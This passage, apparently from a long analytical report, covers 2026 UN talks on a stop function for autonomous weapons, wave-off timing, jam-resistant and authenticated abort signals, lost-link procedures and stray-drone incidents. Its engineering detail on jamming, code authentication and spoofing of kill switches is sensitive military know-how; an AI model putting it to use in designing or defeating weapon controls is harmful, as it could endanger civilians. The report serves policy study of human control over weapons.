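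Pakistan's argument also applies to a lost link, though its delegate did not mention one. If a commander does not know whether a munition will circle, return or continue its attack when the signal drops, they cannot predict what it will do during a ceasefire. After a wrongful strike, investigators would also want a record of whether the munition received an order to stop.

Most of the states that spoke wanted to keep the existing text. Brazil, speaking for 39 parties that included France, Germany and Pakistan, called the specific measures on human control crucial. The African Group supported control measures across a weapon's life cycle but did not want them to constrain lawful development for legitimate defence needs. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, Switzerland called the revised draft a "possible landing zone" and warned that further deletions could cause the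 whole package to fail.

The chair had already removed a paragraph relevant to weapon design. In the December version, it would have had states refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Without the paragraph, the text deals less directly with the production of munitions that nobody can stop and more with the commanders who receive them.

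### The report of 4 September

The group adopted its final report by consensus on Friday 4 September, after stopping the clock to allow more talks that evening. Earlier that day, Türkiye said the text's references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" over a weapon in every phase of its use, according to the United Nations transcript. It also said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

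Türkiye said that paragraph 36(d) allows a weapon to perform autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has already authorized. On this reading, a munition may lawfully go through a period when no order can reach it. This is hard to dispute as a description of current practice, since missiles have done so for decades. The harder question is how long that period may last and what the weapon may attack during it. Türkiye's statement did not include a time limit.

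Türkiye's remark also shows that paragraph 36 still listed specific measures on the last afternoon, and that point (d) now dealt with changes to mission parameters. In December, point (D) had been the deactivation clause. The day before Türkiye's remark, the chair had split one of the measures in this part of the text in two, which would have pushed later points down the list. The new lettering therefore does not mean that the deactivation clause had been removed.

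It also does not prove that the clause stayed in the final text. When the chair went through his changes on 3 September, he did not mention deactivation. Presenting the adopted report the following week, he said that it specified how control and human judgment are exercised, but he did not list the measures. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The December clause should therefore not be quoted as the agreed wording. The authoritative text is the final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

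On 4 September the chair clarified the scope of the text. He recorded the understanding that a system counts as a lethal autonomous weapon because of what it "is capable of" doing, regardless of its designers' purpose or its primary function. A drone that normally attacks targets marked by a pilot, but can search for its own when the link fails, would count. He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping determined by the people carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation, and not a class of targets from which the weapon makes its own choice. The Pentagon's 2023 definition makes nearly the same distinction.

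The report recommended that the convention's Review Conference in November consider and endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty had grown during the year. Varella counted just over 40 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text at the start of the March session and more than 70 by the end of that week. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70, including 66 parties to the convention. The others could not vote in CCW decisions, and because those decisions require consensus, one opponent could block the 66.

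Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties launch negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the proposal failed. The News' *'Killer robots'* reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and the talks ended early on 21 November.

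The parties agreed that a group of governmental experts would "elaborate" an instrument over two years. The group may also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said the path to a legally binding instrument was still open. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one, and Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down".

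The new mandate is stronger than the previous one in one respect, because the group is supposed to develop the instrument itself rather than formulate elements of one. But the states that disagreed about "should", "must" and "control" in September have to agree again, and any of them can still refuse. The process could produce a binding deactivation clause, an advisory one, or none.

The CCW is therefore unlikely to have a binding rule requiring autonomous weapons to have a stop function for at least the next two years, apart from what its existing rules require of mines. The general laws of war still apply, including the duty to cancel an attack in certain circumstances. Some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the convention, where no single country could block the result. Supporters might get a stricter clause that way, but the countries that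 opposed a treaty in November, including some of the largest arms producers, could decline to join.

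## Aborting an attack while an order can still get through

The deactivation clause discussed in Geneva would let states rely on a radio abort. Many loitering munitions already have this feature, which makers usually call a wave-off. It lets a person call off an attack on seeing something the software was not designed to recognize, such as a school bus or a white flag, but the order has to arrive within seconds.

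### From the order to the next attack

The American Switchblade 300 is a 1.7-kilogram munition that fits in a backpack. Its operator watches live video on a tablet, taps a target, arms the munition and commits it to the attack. It then steers itself. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) quotes a company official as saying that it keeps following a marked target even if the target moves.

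If a civilian appears in the camera view of a Switchblade 300, the operator can send a wave-off, which turns the munition away from its target. AeroVironment's data sheet, *Switchblade 300 Block 20* (2025), also lists a "recommit capability", which lets the operator order another attack once the civilian has gone. The sheet does not specify whether a wave-off also disarms the warhead, which could endanger people below if it stayed armed.

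The munition has to be ready for a wave-off before the order comes. In the company's patent *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle*, the aircraft keeps an escape course within reach while it homes in on the target. In a related application of the same name, it must keep enough energy and manoeuvrability to turn away. The designer may therefore have to give up the fastest or steepest possible dive. The patent documents describe an invention and do not prove that the Switchblade works exactly this way.

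What happens after the order varies from model to model.

| Munition | Longest flight | After a wave-off |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 300 Block 20 | About 20 minutes | Flies on, and the operator can order another attack |
| Switchblade 600 | More than 40 minutes | Can attack the same target or a different one, several times if needed |
| Harop | 9 hours | Breaks off the attack; the catalogue gives no further detail |
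| Hero-30 | 30 minutes | Goes back to circling and can attack later |
| Hero-120 | 60 minutes | Goes back to circling by itself, then attacks again or flies to a recovery area |

The crew cannot recover a Switchblade 300. If the battery is running out and no target has appeared, they can destroy it in the air, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. Waving off an attack gives the crew a few more minutes to decide before they have to dispose of the munition. The larger Switchblade 600 gives them longer. According to the company's announcement, *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (ASDNews, 2020), the operator can abort "at any time" if non-combatants appear near the target.

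According to *HAROP* (2025), a brochure from Israel Aerospace Industries, a crew in a control shelter supervises the Harop remotely and can order it to attack or abort in real time. The brochure also presents immunity to satellite-navigation jamming as an answer to communication problems. That immunity helps the Harop navigate, but it does not help an abort order reach it.

Watts and Bode cite a report that IAI's small ROTEM L can fly back and land if nobody authorizes an attack, after which the crew changes the battery and relaunches it. This gives the operator less reason to continue a doubtful attack, because calling it off does not waste the munition. But the crew has to handle a returning aircraft with a live warhead.

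### What makers advertise and what they have demonstrated

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) found that makers or other sources say most of the 24 loitering munitions in their catalogue have an abort or wave-off function. Bode and Watts relied on brochures, press releases and news reports, without using the weapons or watching them being tested, and they warn that the public information has gaps.

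Two of the 24, Israel's Harpy and Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, can abort without an order. They home in on enemy radars, and if the target radar switches off, the software breaks off the attack and the munition resumes circling. This works under jamming, but only the radar switching off triggers it. The Harpy has no camera, so it won't break off the attack if civilians gather around a radar that keeps transmitting. A newer patent from the Switchblade's maker, *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle* (2023), covers an aircraft that turns away when its software detects a change in the scene.

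Public demonstrations have concentrated on hitting the target. IsraelDefense's *Successful Flight Demonstrations for IAI's HAROP Loitering Munitions* (2015) describes Harops circling for hours and then diving with great precision, but mentions aborting only as a capability of the control shelter. MBDA, which made the British Fire Shadow, advertised that an operator could divert it at the last moment if non-combatants appeared, but in the May 2011 demonstration that Watts and Bode describe, the operator selected a target and hit it.

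This is good evidence that armies want a wave-off and that companies build one, but it reveals little about how often a wave-off works. A test report would need to include the munition's speed, its distance from the target and the state of the link at each abort order, along with the number of munitions that turned away.

### The last abort point

Suppose a munition is diving at 80 metres per second with 1,200 metres left to travel, so it will hit the target in 15 seconds. The operator takes 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and decide to abort, the order takes 0.5 seconds to arrive, and the munition needs 3 seconds to pull away. Aborting the attack therefore takes 5 seconds, during which the munition travels 400 metres.

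The last abort point, the latest moment for sending the order, comes 3.5 seconds before impact, when the munition is 280 metres out. If a child runs into the picture at 500 metres, the operator can still prevent the impact. At 350 metres, less than a second remains before the abort point, which is too little time to react, however good the link is. Video that reaches the operator half a second late takes away another 40 metres, because the munition travels that far before the operator sees the image.

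In general, the distance at which a problem has to become visible is

distance = speed × (decision time + link delay + pull-away time)

Speed matters more than the formula suggests, because a faster munition also takes longer to turn. If the same munition dived at 160 metres per second and could turn no harder, pulling away would take about 6 seconds instead of 3. The total would be 8 seconds and 1,280 metres, which is longer than the whole dive, so the operator would have to spot the problem before the dive began.

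The deadline for an abort order can also come earlier because the ground blocks the radio signal as the munition descends. The munition in the earlier radio-horizon example, 50 kilometres from its control mast, lost contact below a height of about 80 metres. In a 15-degree dive, it would reach that height about 310 metres from the target. The order would have to arrive before then, even though the munition could still turn away at 240 metres.

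It is unclear exactly what the published figures for real weapons measure. GlobalSecurity's *Switchblade* says only that the operator can wave off the US Army's Switchblade "up to seconds prior to impact". A secondary database entry, GlobalMilitary's *Switchblade 300*, gives four seconds. The Israeli company Elbit has advertised two seconds for its SkyStriker.

At 80 metres per second, the example munition travels 160 metres in two seconds, which is less than it needs to pull away. The SkyStriker may dive more slowly or turn more sharply, but the two-second figure probably leaves out the operator's reaction time. An operator who needs 1.5 seconds to react would have to see the child at least 3.5 seconds before impact to use a two-second abort.

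IAI's claim that another munition, the Mini Harpy, allows "cessation of attack at any stage" cannot be literally true, because no aircraft can turn away in the last tenth of a second before impact. The claim appears in Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, where the company promises control up to the last moment.

Buyers could more usefully ask for the shortest distance from the target at which an average operator, on a link with realistic delays, can still prevent the impact. A crew that knew this distance could check the surroundings one last time before the munition reached that point, and would know that the video could no longer help them stop the attack after it.

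### A stop message small enough to survive jamming

Live video needs millions of bits per second, while a stop order can consist of one number that both ends agreed on before launch. Because the order is so short, engineers can send it slowly and spread it over a wide band of frequencies, which makes it harder to jam. The transmitter sends each bit as a long, rapidly changing pattern that the receiver already knows. When the receiver compares the incoming signal with this pattern, the pieces of the message add up, while most of the jamming doesn't match and averages out.

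The benefit, called processing gain, is roughly the bandwidth divided by the data rate. Ten bits per second spread over 10 megahertz gives a gain of one million, or 60 decibels (every 10 decibels is a factor of ten). Video at 2 megabits per second over the same band gives a gain of only five, or 7 decibels.

Suppose the jamming is 400 times as strong as the signal at both ends of the link, as it was at the drone in the earlier example of a nearby jammer. After processing, the stop message is 2,500 times as strong as the jamming, but the video is only one-eightieth as strong as the jamming. A signal ten times as strong as the noise is usually enough, according to Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*. The operator could therefore lose the video and still get a stop order through.

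A jammer near the target mainly threatens the uplink, which carries the stop order. Very strong jamming can also overload the receiver before it processes the signal.

A channel made as resistant to jamming as possible could be so slow that the stop order arrives after the impact. At 10 bits per second, a 32-bit stop code takes 3.2 seconds to send. In the example dive, this raises the total from 5 seconds to 8.2, and the operator has to see the child at 656 metres instead of 400. At 100 bits per second, the code takes about a third of a second and the distance is 426 metres. The gain falls to 50 decibels, which is still plenty against jamming of that strength.

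Processing gain does not help if a hill blocks the signal or the munition has dropped below the radio horizon. The receiver also has to be powered on and synchronized with the transmitter's pattern.

An operator who sends a one-way order gets no confirmation. With the video gone, the operator cannot see whether the munition has turned away and must assume it may still attack. The munition could send back an equally short reply over the same kind of channel, but if no reply comes, the operator cannot tell whether the order or the reply was lost. The operator should keep repeating the order and warn anyone near the target who can be reached.

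Wahid Nawabi, chief executive of the Switchblade's maker, has suggested that a future version could find targets itself, leaving the operator only to confirm one. Watts and Bode quote him describing this as a "brief burst of communication rather than continuous control". One burst is enough to permit an attack because the operator can choose when to send it, but a stop order may become necessary at any moment until the last abort point, so the receiver has to stay on after permission arrives.

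### Proving that the order is genuine

The receiver has to authenticate each stop order to guard against false ones, by checking that the sender knows a secret and that the order is new. If it didn't check that the order was new, an enemy could record a real stop order and replay it later.

The Switchblade 300's control link supports AES-256, a widely used encryption standard, according to AeroVironment's data sheet. Encryption keeps an enemy from reading the messages, but whether the munition can detect forged or repeated ones depends on how the designers have used the encryption, which the data sheet does not cover.

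People can authenticate each other by exchanging questions and answers. For example, to order a US nuclear strike, the president has to give the right response to letters that a duty officer reads out, according to War on the Rocks. This requires two-way communication. A munition that can only receive messages cannot send a question, so it must be launched with everything it needs to authenticate an order.

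Frankel proposed storing a random 32-bit number in each missile as the code for its destruct order. There are about 4.3 billion such numbers, so if the receiver stops accepting codes after 100 wrong attempts, someone guessing at random has about one chance in 43 million of finding the right one. The code works only once, because anyone listening learns it when the owner sends it. One use is enough to destroy a missile, but an operator may wave off a loitering munition several times in one flight, so each order needs a new code.

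A forged self-destruct order destroys the munition, while a forged wave-off wastes only a few minutes because the operator can send the munition back to attack. However, an enemy who could forge one wave-off after another could prevent every attack. A designer could reasonably require stricter authentication for self-destruct orders than for wave-offs. Stricter checks also reject more genuine orders that arrive slightly damaged, and people can die if a genuine wave-off is rejected.

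Armies also have to decide how many munitions should share a code. If each has its own, a thief who steals one code can stop only one weapon. But stopping 500 munitions one after another would take almost 27 minutes if each required 32 bits sent at 10 bits per second. A single shared code would take about three seconds, but anyone who stole it could stop all 500. Giving separate codes to groups of munitions is a compromise, and the right group size depends on whether commanders worry more about theft or about having to stop everything at once.

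### The argument over destroying nuclear missiles in flight

The fullest discussion of this trade-off is about nuclear missiles. Test missiles usually carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if the missile flies off course. Nuclear-armed missiles had no such device in 1990, according to Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, so nobody could stop one that a crew had launched by mistake or without permission.

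He had already called for a remedy in *Post-Launch Missile Control Could Prevent Accidental War* (1988). In the 1990 paper he pointed out that the 1971 Accidents Agreement obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to have one. It required a country whose nuclear weapon was involved in an accident that risked detonation to make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. He searched archives and asked former senior officials but found no official study of how to do this to a weapon in flight.

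In Frankel's design, radar or satellites would report every launch to a control centre. If a launch was unauthorised, the centre would send the missile a destruct code through satellites and tell the target country where to look. Frankel calculated that a satellite in high orbit would need no more than 12 watts, even if it sent 50 different codes six times each within ten minutes. A slow stop message on the battlefield has the same advantage of needing little power.

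The 12-watt figure allows for noise in the receiver but not for jamming. That is reasonable for an accidental launch, since the country about to be hit wants the order to arrive. Defenders on a battlefield would also want the munition to turn away, but their jammers block stop orders along with other signals.

Disarming the warhead by radio would be the cheapest method, but Frankel thought it was not enough, because the target country had to be convinced that the weapon was gone before deciding to retaliate. He suggested that a cruise missile, which flies like an aircraft, could be ordered to turn toward an uninhabited place, climb to where others could see it and switch on a beacon. The same idea would suit a loitering munition, because its intended victims cannot tell a successful abort from an attack that has not happened yet.

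The US Air Force's Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the country's land-based nuclear missiles, had rejected the idea long before. Its commander, General Thomas Power, warned that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let enemy agents "dud" the weapons. SAC kept command-destruct devices off its operational missiles for fear that the Soviets would find a way to set them all off in flight, according to Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*. The country would then have been unable to retaliate when it needed to, and the threat of retaliation was the reason for having the missiles.

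To guard against this, Frankel proposed that the owner change the codes regularly, store them in separate places and split some of them so that a thief would need pieces from more than one centre. He also proposed a "disable code" for wartime. Once leaders had irrevocably decided to attack, they could send it to shut off the destruct receivers permanently, making stolen destruct codes useless.

He concluded that there was no scientific, cryptographic or logical reason to reject the system on grounds of national security. This goes too far, because the disable code protects the missiles only if leaders have time to send it and their command centres still work, which a surprise attack might prevent. He also conceded that no general principle could reduce the risk of espionage to zero. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that a president would want to hear that there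 was no risk.

The disable code also removes the stop function as soon as the war starts. That may be acceptable for a nuclear strike that leaders do not intend to recall. It would be a bad model for loitering munitions, because operators may need to abort an attack during the fighting if an ambulance appears or a ceasefire begins.

Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that the extra equipment would make missiles more complicated and less reliable. But they disliked even more the idea of locks that could prevent them from launching, and if forced to choose, they leaned towards a system that acted after launch. After the Cold War, former senator Sam Nunn proposed that the United States, Russia and other countries fit self-destruct devices to their nuclear missiles, arguing that this would be cheaper and more effective against accidental launches than missile defence (Cole, 2001).

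SAC's objection is much weaker for a loitering munition that an operator controls by radio. The munition already accepts orders in flight, so an enemy who could forge them could already steer it off target, and adding a wave-off would give that enemy little extra. A ballistic missile accepts no orders after launch, so a destruct receiver would give an enemy a new way to interfere with it. A munition that can do more without a link is more like the missile, and its designers have to decide whether a receiver meant mainly to stop it is worth the risk. The loss of one munition to a forged order is small, which favours fitting the receiver as long as one stolen code cannot stop thousands of munitions.

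A reliable way to abort can also encourage people to launch too early. Frankel expected his system to make the threat of "launch on warning" (firing missiles before the enemy's have landed) more credible, because leaders would have about 20 more minutes to find out whether the warning was false. He acknowledged the argument that a president might then "play chicken" with nuclear weapons, but thought it unrealistic. The temptation to launch early is stronger with a cheap munition. A crew that is unsure whether a truck is a valid target may launch anyway, expecting to look more closely during the flight and abort if necessary. If jamming then blocks the link, the crew cannot stop an attack it would not have launched without the option to abort.

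## Choosing what the weapon does when the link drops

Once jamming has cut the link, the munition follows its lost-link procedure, which its designers or crew chose before launch. Unarmed drones have lost-link procedures too. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, a rule for US air traffic controllers, lists what a drone's procedure should include: a route, places to circle, altitudes, communications procedures and points where the aircraft can come down if nobody can recover it.

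For an unarmed drone, the usual choice is to fly home. Many local laws require this, according to DeltaQuad's manual page *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*. The choice is harder for a weapon, because it may come back with a live warhead and no one in control.

### The possible procedures

The table's last column shows whether each procedure would satisfy the US rule that a weapon must end the engagement or get operator input when it reaches its time or area limit.

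| Procedure | Navigation it needs | Fuel or battery it needs | Satisfies the US rule at the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to a target a person has chosen | Little, if the seeker can see the target | Enough to reach the target | No; the attack has to finish before the limit |
| Continue searching | Enough to stay inside the area | Enough for the rest of the search | No |
| Hold and wait | Enough to stay in place | Enough to wait and then do something else | Yes, if the weapon cannot attack without new permission |
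| Return | Enough to find the way home | Enough for the whole trip back | Yes |
| Fly to a preset crash point | Enough to reach the point | Enough to reach the point | Yes |
| Disarm | None | Almost none | Yes |

When the link drops late in an attack, it makes sense for the weapon to continue to the target a person has chosen. A jammer beside the target then can't protect it, and the person made the decision only seconds earlier. But nobody can call off the attack if a bus pulls up or friendly troops reach the target first. That danger grows with the time between the decision and the impact.

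If the link drops before anyone has chosen a target and the munition keeps searching, its software selects the target. Armed forces want this for missions deep in enemy territory, where they expect no link. This procedure is the most dangerous for civilians and friendly troops, because the munition can attack anything that matches its stored target descriptions without any person having considered the attack.

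Holding gives the crew time to move an antenna or send up a relay drone, but it also gives enemy air defences time to shoot. Holding depends on navigation, because a munition that circles without knowing its position drifts with the wind. A wind of 10 metres per second would carry it 6 kilometres in ten minutes, out of a search area 5 kilometres across.

A drone that holds also needs a plan for what to do next. DeltaQuad says that if the crew has paused its drone in flight and the link-loss trigger is off, the drone holds until the link returns or the battery runs low. A U.S. Air Force flight plan for the RQ-7B Shadow, a reconnaissance drone, names a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point", where the aircraft waits and can also come down.

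Returning saves the munition for another attempt, provided it can land. But friendly air defence crews may mistake it for an enemy drone, and an enemy who follows it will find the launch site. Returning also becomes impossible partway through the flight. Suppose a munition has a 60-minute battery, flies at 100 kilometres an hour and searches an area 30 kilometres away. The trip takes 18 minutes each way, so the munition must turn back by minute 42. A headwind of 30 kilometres an hour on the way back moves that deadline to about minute 34. After that, the munition needs a different procedure, such as flying to a crash point.

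With a crash point, the crew loses the munition, but it comes down away from the target and the crew. The choice of place may be dangerously out of date, since a field that was empty on the map may now have displaced families camping in it.

Disarming is the only procedure that works without navigation, and designers can combine it with any of the others. But if the crew can't reverse the disarming, a few seconds of jamming makes the weapon useless.

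### Deciding that the link is gone

The munition's software can't observe jamming or a broken antenna directly. It can only count the expected signals that fail to arrive. Suppose the ground station sends a short check-in signal every second and, even on a usable link, one in five gets lost at random. If the software declared the link lost after a single miss, it would do so constantly. For a flight with N signals, each with a chance p of getting lost, the expected number of false alarms from a threshold of n misses in a row is roughly

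false alarms = N × (1 − p) × pⁿ

A 20-minute flight has 1,200 signals. With a threshold of five missed signals in a row, about one flight in four would have a false alarm, and with a threshold of ten, about one in 10,000 would. Real losses come in clusters, for example when the munition passes behind a hill, so the true rates would be higher.

A higher threshold for declaring the link lost takes longer to reach. A ten-second delay hardly matters while a munition is flying to the search area, but it is two-thirds of a 15-second dive. Designers therefore need to set a lower threshold for the dive or decide beforehand what the weapon will do if it loses contact during the dive.

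It helps to have an intermediate state between a healthy link and a lost one. A manual from the surveying company Topcon describes a drone with two independent links. If one fails, the pilot sees a "link weak" warning and keeps full control. The link-loss procedure starts only when both fail. Pilots have to choose one of three link-loss procedures each time they switch the drone on, because each flight may need a different one.

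For a weapon, a cautious version of this logic could work as follows.

| State | What puts the weapon in it | What the weapon may do | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link healthy | Genuine check-in signals arrive regularly | Follow the operator's orders | Several missed signals, or the loss of one of two links |
| Link doubtful | Too few misses to reach the threshold | Keep trying to make contact, and start no new attack | Regular signals again, or enough misses to reach the threshold |
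| Link lost | Misses reach the threshold | Carry out the procedure set for that phase of the flight | Several genuine signals in a row |
| Link restored | Contact has returned, but no new permission | Report its position, fuel and target, and wait | A new order from the operator, or another loss of contact |

The check-in signals have to confirm contact in both directions. If only the downlink fails, the munition still receives every check-in, but the operator receives nothing from the munition. Designers can have each check-in acknowledge the munition's latest report, so that the munition also treats a missing acknowledgement as a missed check-in.

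A weapon that regains contact should get permission before it resumes an attack, because it may have missed an order or a change at the target while the link was down. Suppose contact fails at minute 10, the operator sends a wave-off at minute 12 and contact returns at minute 15. The munition won't receive the wave-off unless the operator repeats it. The target may also have moved, or another crew may already have hit it. For the same reason, the receiver should discard any permission that arrives late.

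Waiting for permission also keeps a munition from switching repeatedly between attacking and breaking off at the edge of a jammed area, where contact may come and go every few seconds. However, contact may fail again before the operator can answer, and the munition then misses a good opportunity to attack.

### Weapons built to attack without a link

In its basic form, Israel's Harpy doesn't depend on a link after launch, so it doesn't need a lost-link procedure. IAI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025) describes it as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget", and according to the company's product page, crews can launch it without knowing where the target is. It flies to a set area and searches for radar signals on preset frequencies. Watts and Bode give its endurance as nine hours. If a ceasefire began one hour after launch, the munition could still attack a radar up to eight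 hours later, unless the crew had set an earlier limit. Watts and Bode also cite work on a data link for an upgraded version, so crews may be able to reach some Harpys in flight.

Searching for radars is easier to justify than searching for vehicles, because few civilians operate anything that resembles an air defence radar. It also serves the military purpose if the crew switches off its radar to avoid attack, because the radar can't support air defence while it is off. But a matching frequency doesn't prove that a radar belongs to the enemy, so the search area has to exclude friendly radars.

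If the newer Harpy NG doesn't find the target its operator chose, it can attack a secondary target or ditch in a designated area, according to a press report that Watts and Bode cite. The choice between the two affects the risk to people living nearby. The smaller Mini Harpy can be set to operator control or full autonomy, according to IAI. Buyers should find out whether losing the link can switch it from operator control to full autonomy, because jamming could then lead to an attack that no person had approved.

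Britain's Brimstone, an anti-tank missile fired from aircraft, has tighter limits. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, by RAF weapons officer Mulholland (2006), lists the settings for each missile: the target's position, the pattern of attack, and the distances at which the search starts, the search stops and the missile destroys itself. The missile first flies without searching, which protects friendly troops near the start of its path. It then searches for vehicles in what CSIS calls a "kill box". If it finds none before the stop-search distance, it flies on to the self-destruct point.

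This is good evidence for the settings, because it comes from the force that used the missile, but weaker evidence that the self-destruct works. In trials, 21 of the 22 missiles the air force fired hit their targets, but a hit tests only the seeker and guidance. The briefing listed a data link as a future improvement, so crews at that time could not stop a missile after firing it. This matters less than for the Harpy, because Brimstone is supersonic and its flight is short. Newer versions remain in use. Think Defence reports that in October 2026 the British defence ministry announced clearances for Brimstone 3 on its Protector drone.

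Storm Shadow, a British-French cruise missile, attacks fixed or stationary targets such as bunkers. As it approaches, an infrared seeker compares the view ahead with a stored picture of the target, according to the maker's *Storm Shadow datasheet* (2019). If the missile can't find the target, it diverts to a preset crash point, according to UK Defence Journal's *The use of Storm Shadow missiles by Ukraine*. This second claim is less well established because it comes from the trade press.

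With this design, the missile ends its attack if it can't confirm the target, without needing to receive a message. But the seeker confirms only that the missile has found the right structure. The building will still match the stored picture even if families have moved in since the planners stored it.

The War Zone's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* points out that radio jamming doesn't affect such infrared seekers. It adds that the missiles carrying them cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars each and have narrow, clearly defined uses. Planners can study one bunker for days before a strike, but a crew hunting trucks with a cheap drone has no comparable picture of its target to load. Storm Shadow's record is therefore a poor guide to how safely that drone would behave on its own.

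### Aircraft that did not follow their procedure

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. It should have returned to base, but it veered northwest, according to FlightGlobal. It flew 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington, a Navy captain said in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). The operators regained control after about half an hour by switching to another ground station.

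The Navy found a software anomaly and restricted the aircraft's flights. The Register adds that an operator's action contributed. The Fire Scout had a sensible lost-link procedure, but its software failed to carry it out. The flight ended safely because there was a second way to contact the aircraft.

On 13 September 2009, U.S. Air Force operators lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission, and it stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghanistan. A crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote area, where it hit a mountainside without injuring anyone, according to the Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), which draws on leaked Pentagon documents, adds that the Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan, and that an F-15E shot it with a missile after repeated attempts to regain control failed.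 The Air Force promised an investigation, but no published explanation of why the Reaper kept going has been found.

Two smaller MQ-1 Predators had also failed to return that year. One, carrying a Hellfire missile, lost contact on 20 April and crashed, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). The other lost its downlink on 13 May. Nobody found it or its crash site, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009).

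These four cases can't provide a failure rate without a count of the times drones lost contact and flew home as planned. But they show that a lost-link procedure needs testing like any other safety function. Shooting down a stray drone is a poor substitute for a working procedure, because it works only when someone can track the aircraft and reach it in time. A munition that fits in a backpack is far harder to find than a Reaper.

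### Jammed drones in other countries

In 2026, Ukrainian attack drones repeatedly strayed into countries that were not at war. On 25 March one hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station, less than 50 kilometres from a Russian port that Ukraine was attacking. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that another exploded in Latvia the same night. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026) recounts that a drone crashed near an oil storage site in Latvia in May, and that the political crisis that followed led the prime minister to resign. On 19 May a NATO jet shot down a drone over Estonia.

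By early December, Estonia alone had counted 39 drone entries into its airspace on 12 days, and six drones had fallen on its territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026).

Officials mostly blame Russian jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation. Ukraine says Russia steers the drones into NATO countries on purpose, but Military Times found it unclear whether the diversion was deliberate or a side effect of Russia protecting its ports. Estonia's defence minister says human or technical errors in setting routes are also possible causes. The flights are long, and a one-degree heading error puts a drone about 17 kilometres off course after 1,000 kilometres.

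As with the Shahed-type drones, many of these cases were probably navigation failures rather than control-link failures. They are still relevant to lost-link procedures, because a munition that has lost its link and accepts a false position may fly to a town in another country when it is meant to return home.

Estonia has looked to "kill switches" as a remedy. In May, Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, said drones had built-in systems that could destroy them remotely or automatically if they went off course, according to RTVI's *Эстония призвала Украину к дисциплине в небе из-за дронов*. Головне в Україні's *Естонія очікує від України кращого контролю над безпілотниками після інцидентів у Балтії*, which draws on the same Estonian report, says only that Estonia and Ukraine had discussed using the switches.

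Drones kept arriving after that, with at least four entering Baltic airspace in one night in November, according to Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*. An automatic switch doesn't need a link as a remote one does, but it does need the drone's true position. If spoofing makes the drone's computer calculate that it is on course, the switch will not trigger. Designers can reduce this risk by having the drone check its satellite position against onboard motion sensors or the terrain below, and treat a large disagreement as a reason to stop.

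In the clearest case of a lost control link, Ukraine confirmed that it lost control of four naval drones, apparently to Russian electronic warfare, the day before one of them exploded in the Romanian port of Constanța (Popescu, *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones*, 2026). The drone was tangled in a floating pollution barrier about three nautical miles inside the harbour entrance (The Maritime Executive, *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta*, 2026). Ukraine had warned Romania, which evacuated the area. The drone blew itself up near an oil terminal on 5 June, about four hours after the authorities learned of it (MarineLink, *Maritime Drone Self-Detonates in Constanta Port*, 2026). Nobody was hurt.

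The trigger for the explosion is not publicly known. If the drone was carrying out a lost-link procedure, it did so in nearly the worst place, when it could have exploded or disarmed itself in open water the day before. Romania's defence minister later asked Ukraine to make its naval drones self-destruct on entering Romanian waters, according to RT's *NATO member asks Ukraine to add self-destruct function to stray drones*. RT is a Russian state outlet with an interest in embarrassing Ukraine, so the report needs caution. Spoofing could keep the proposed self-destruct function from working, as it could with Estonia's automatic switch.

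### Does stopping reward jamming?

If every weapon aborted when its link dropped, armed forces would lose lawful, well-planned attacks, and their enemies would buy more jammers. Militaries have also long accepted weapons that nobody can recall. Lipton (2023) points out in *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms* that homing missiles generally cannot be recalled after firing.

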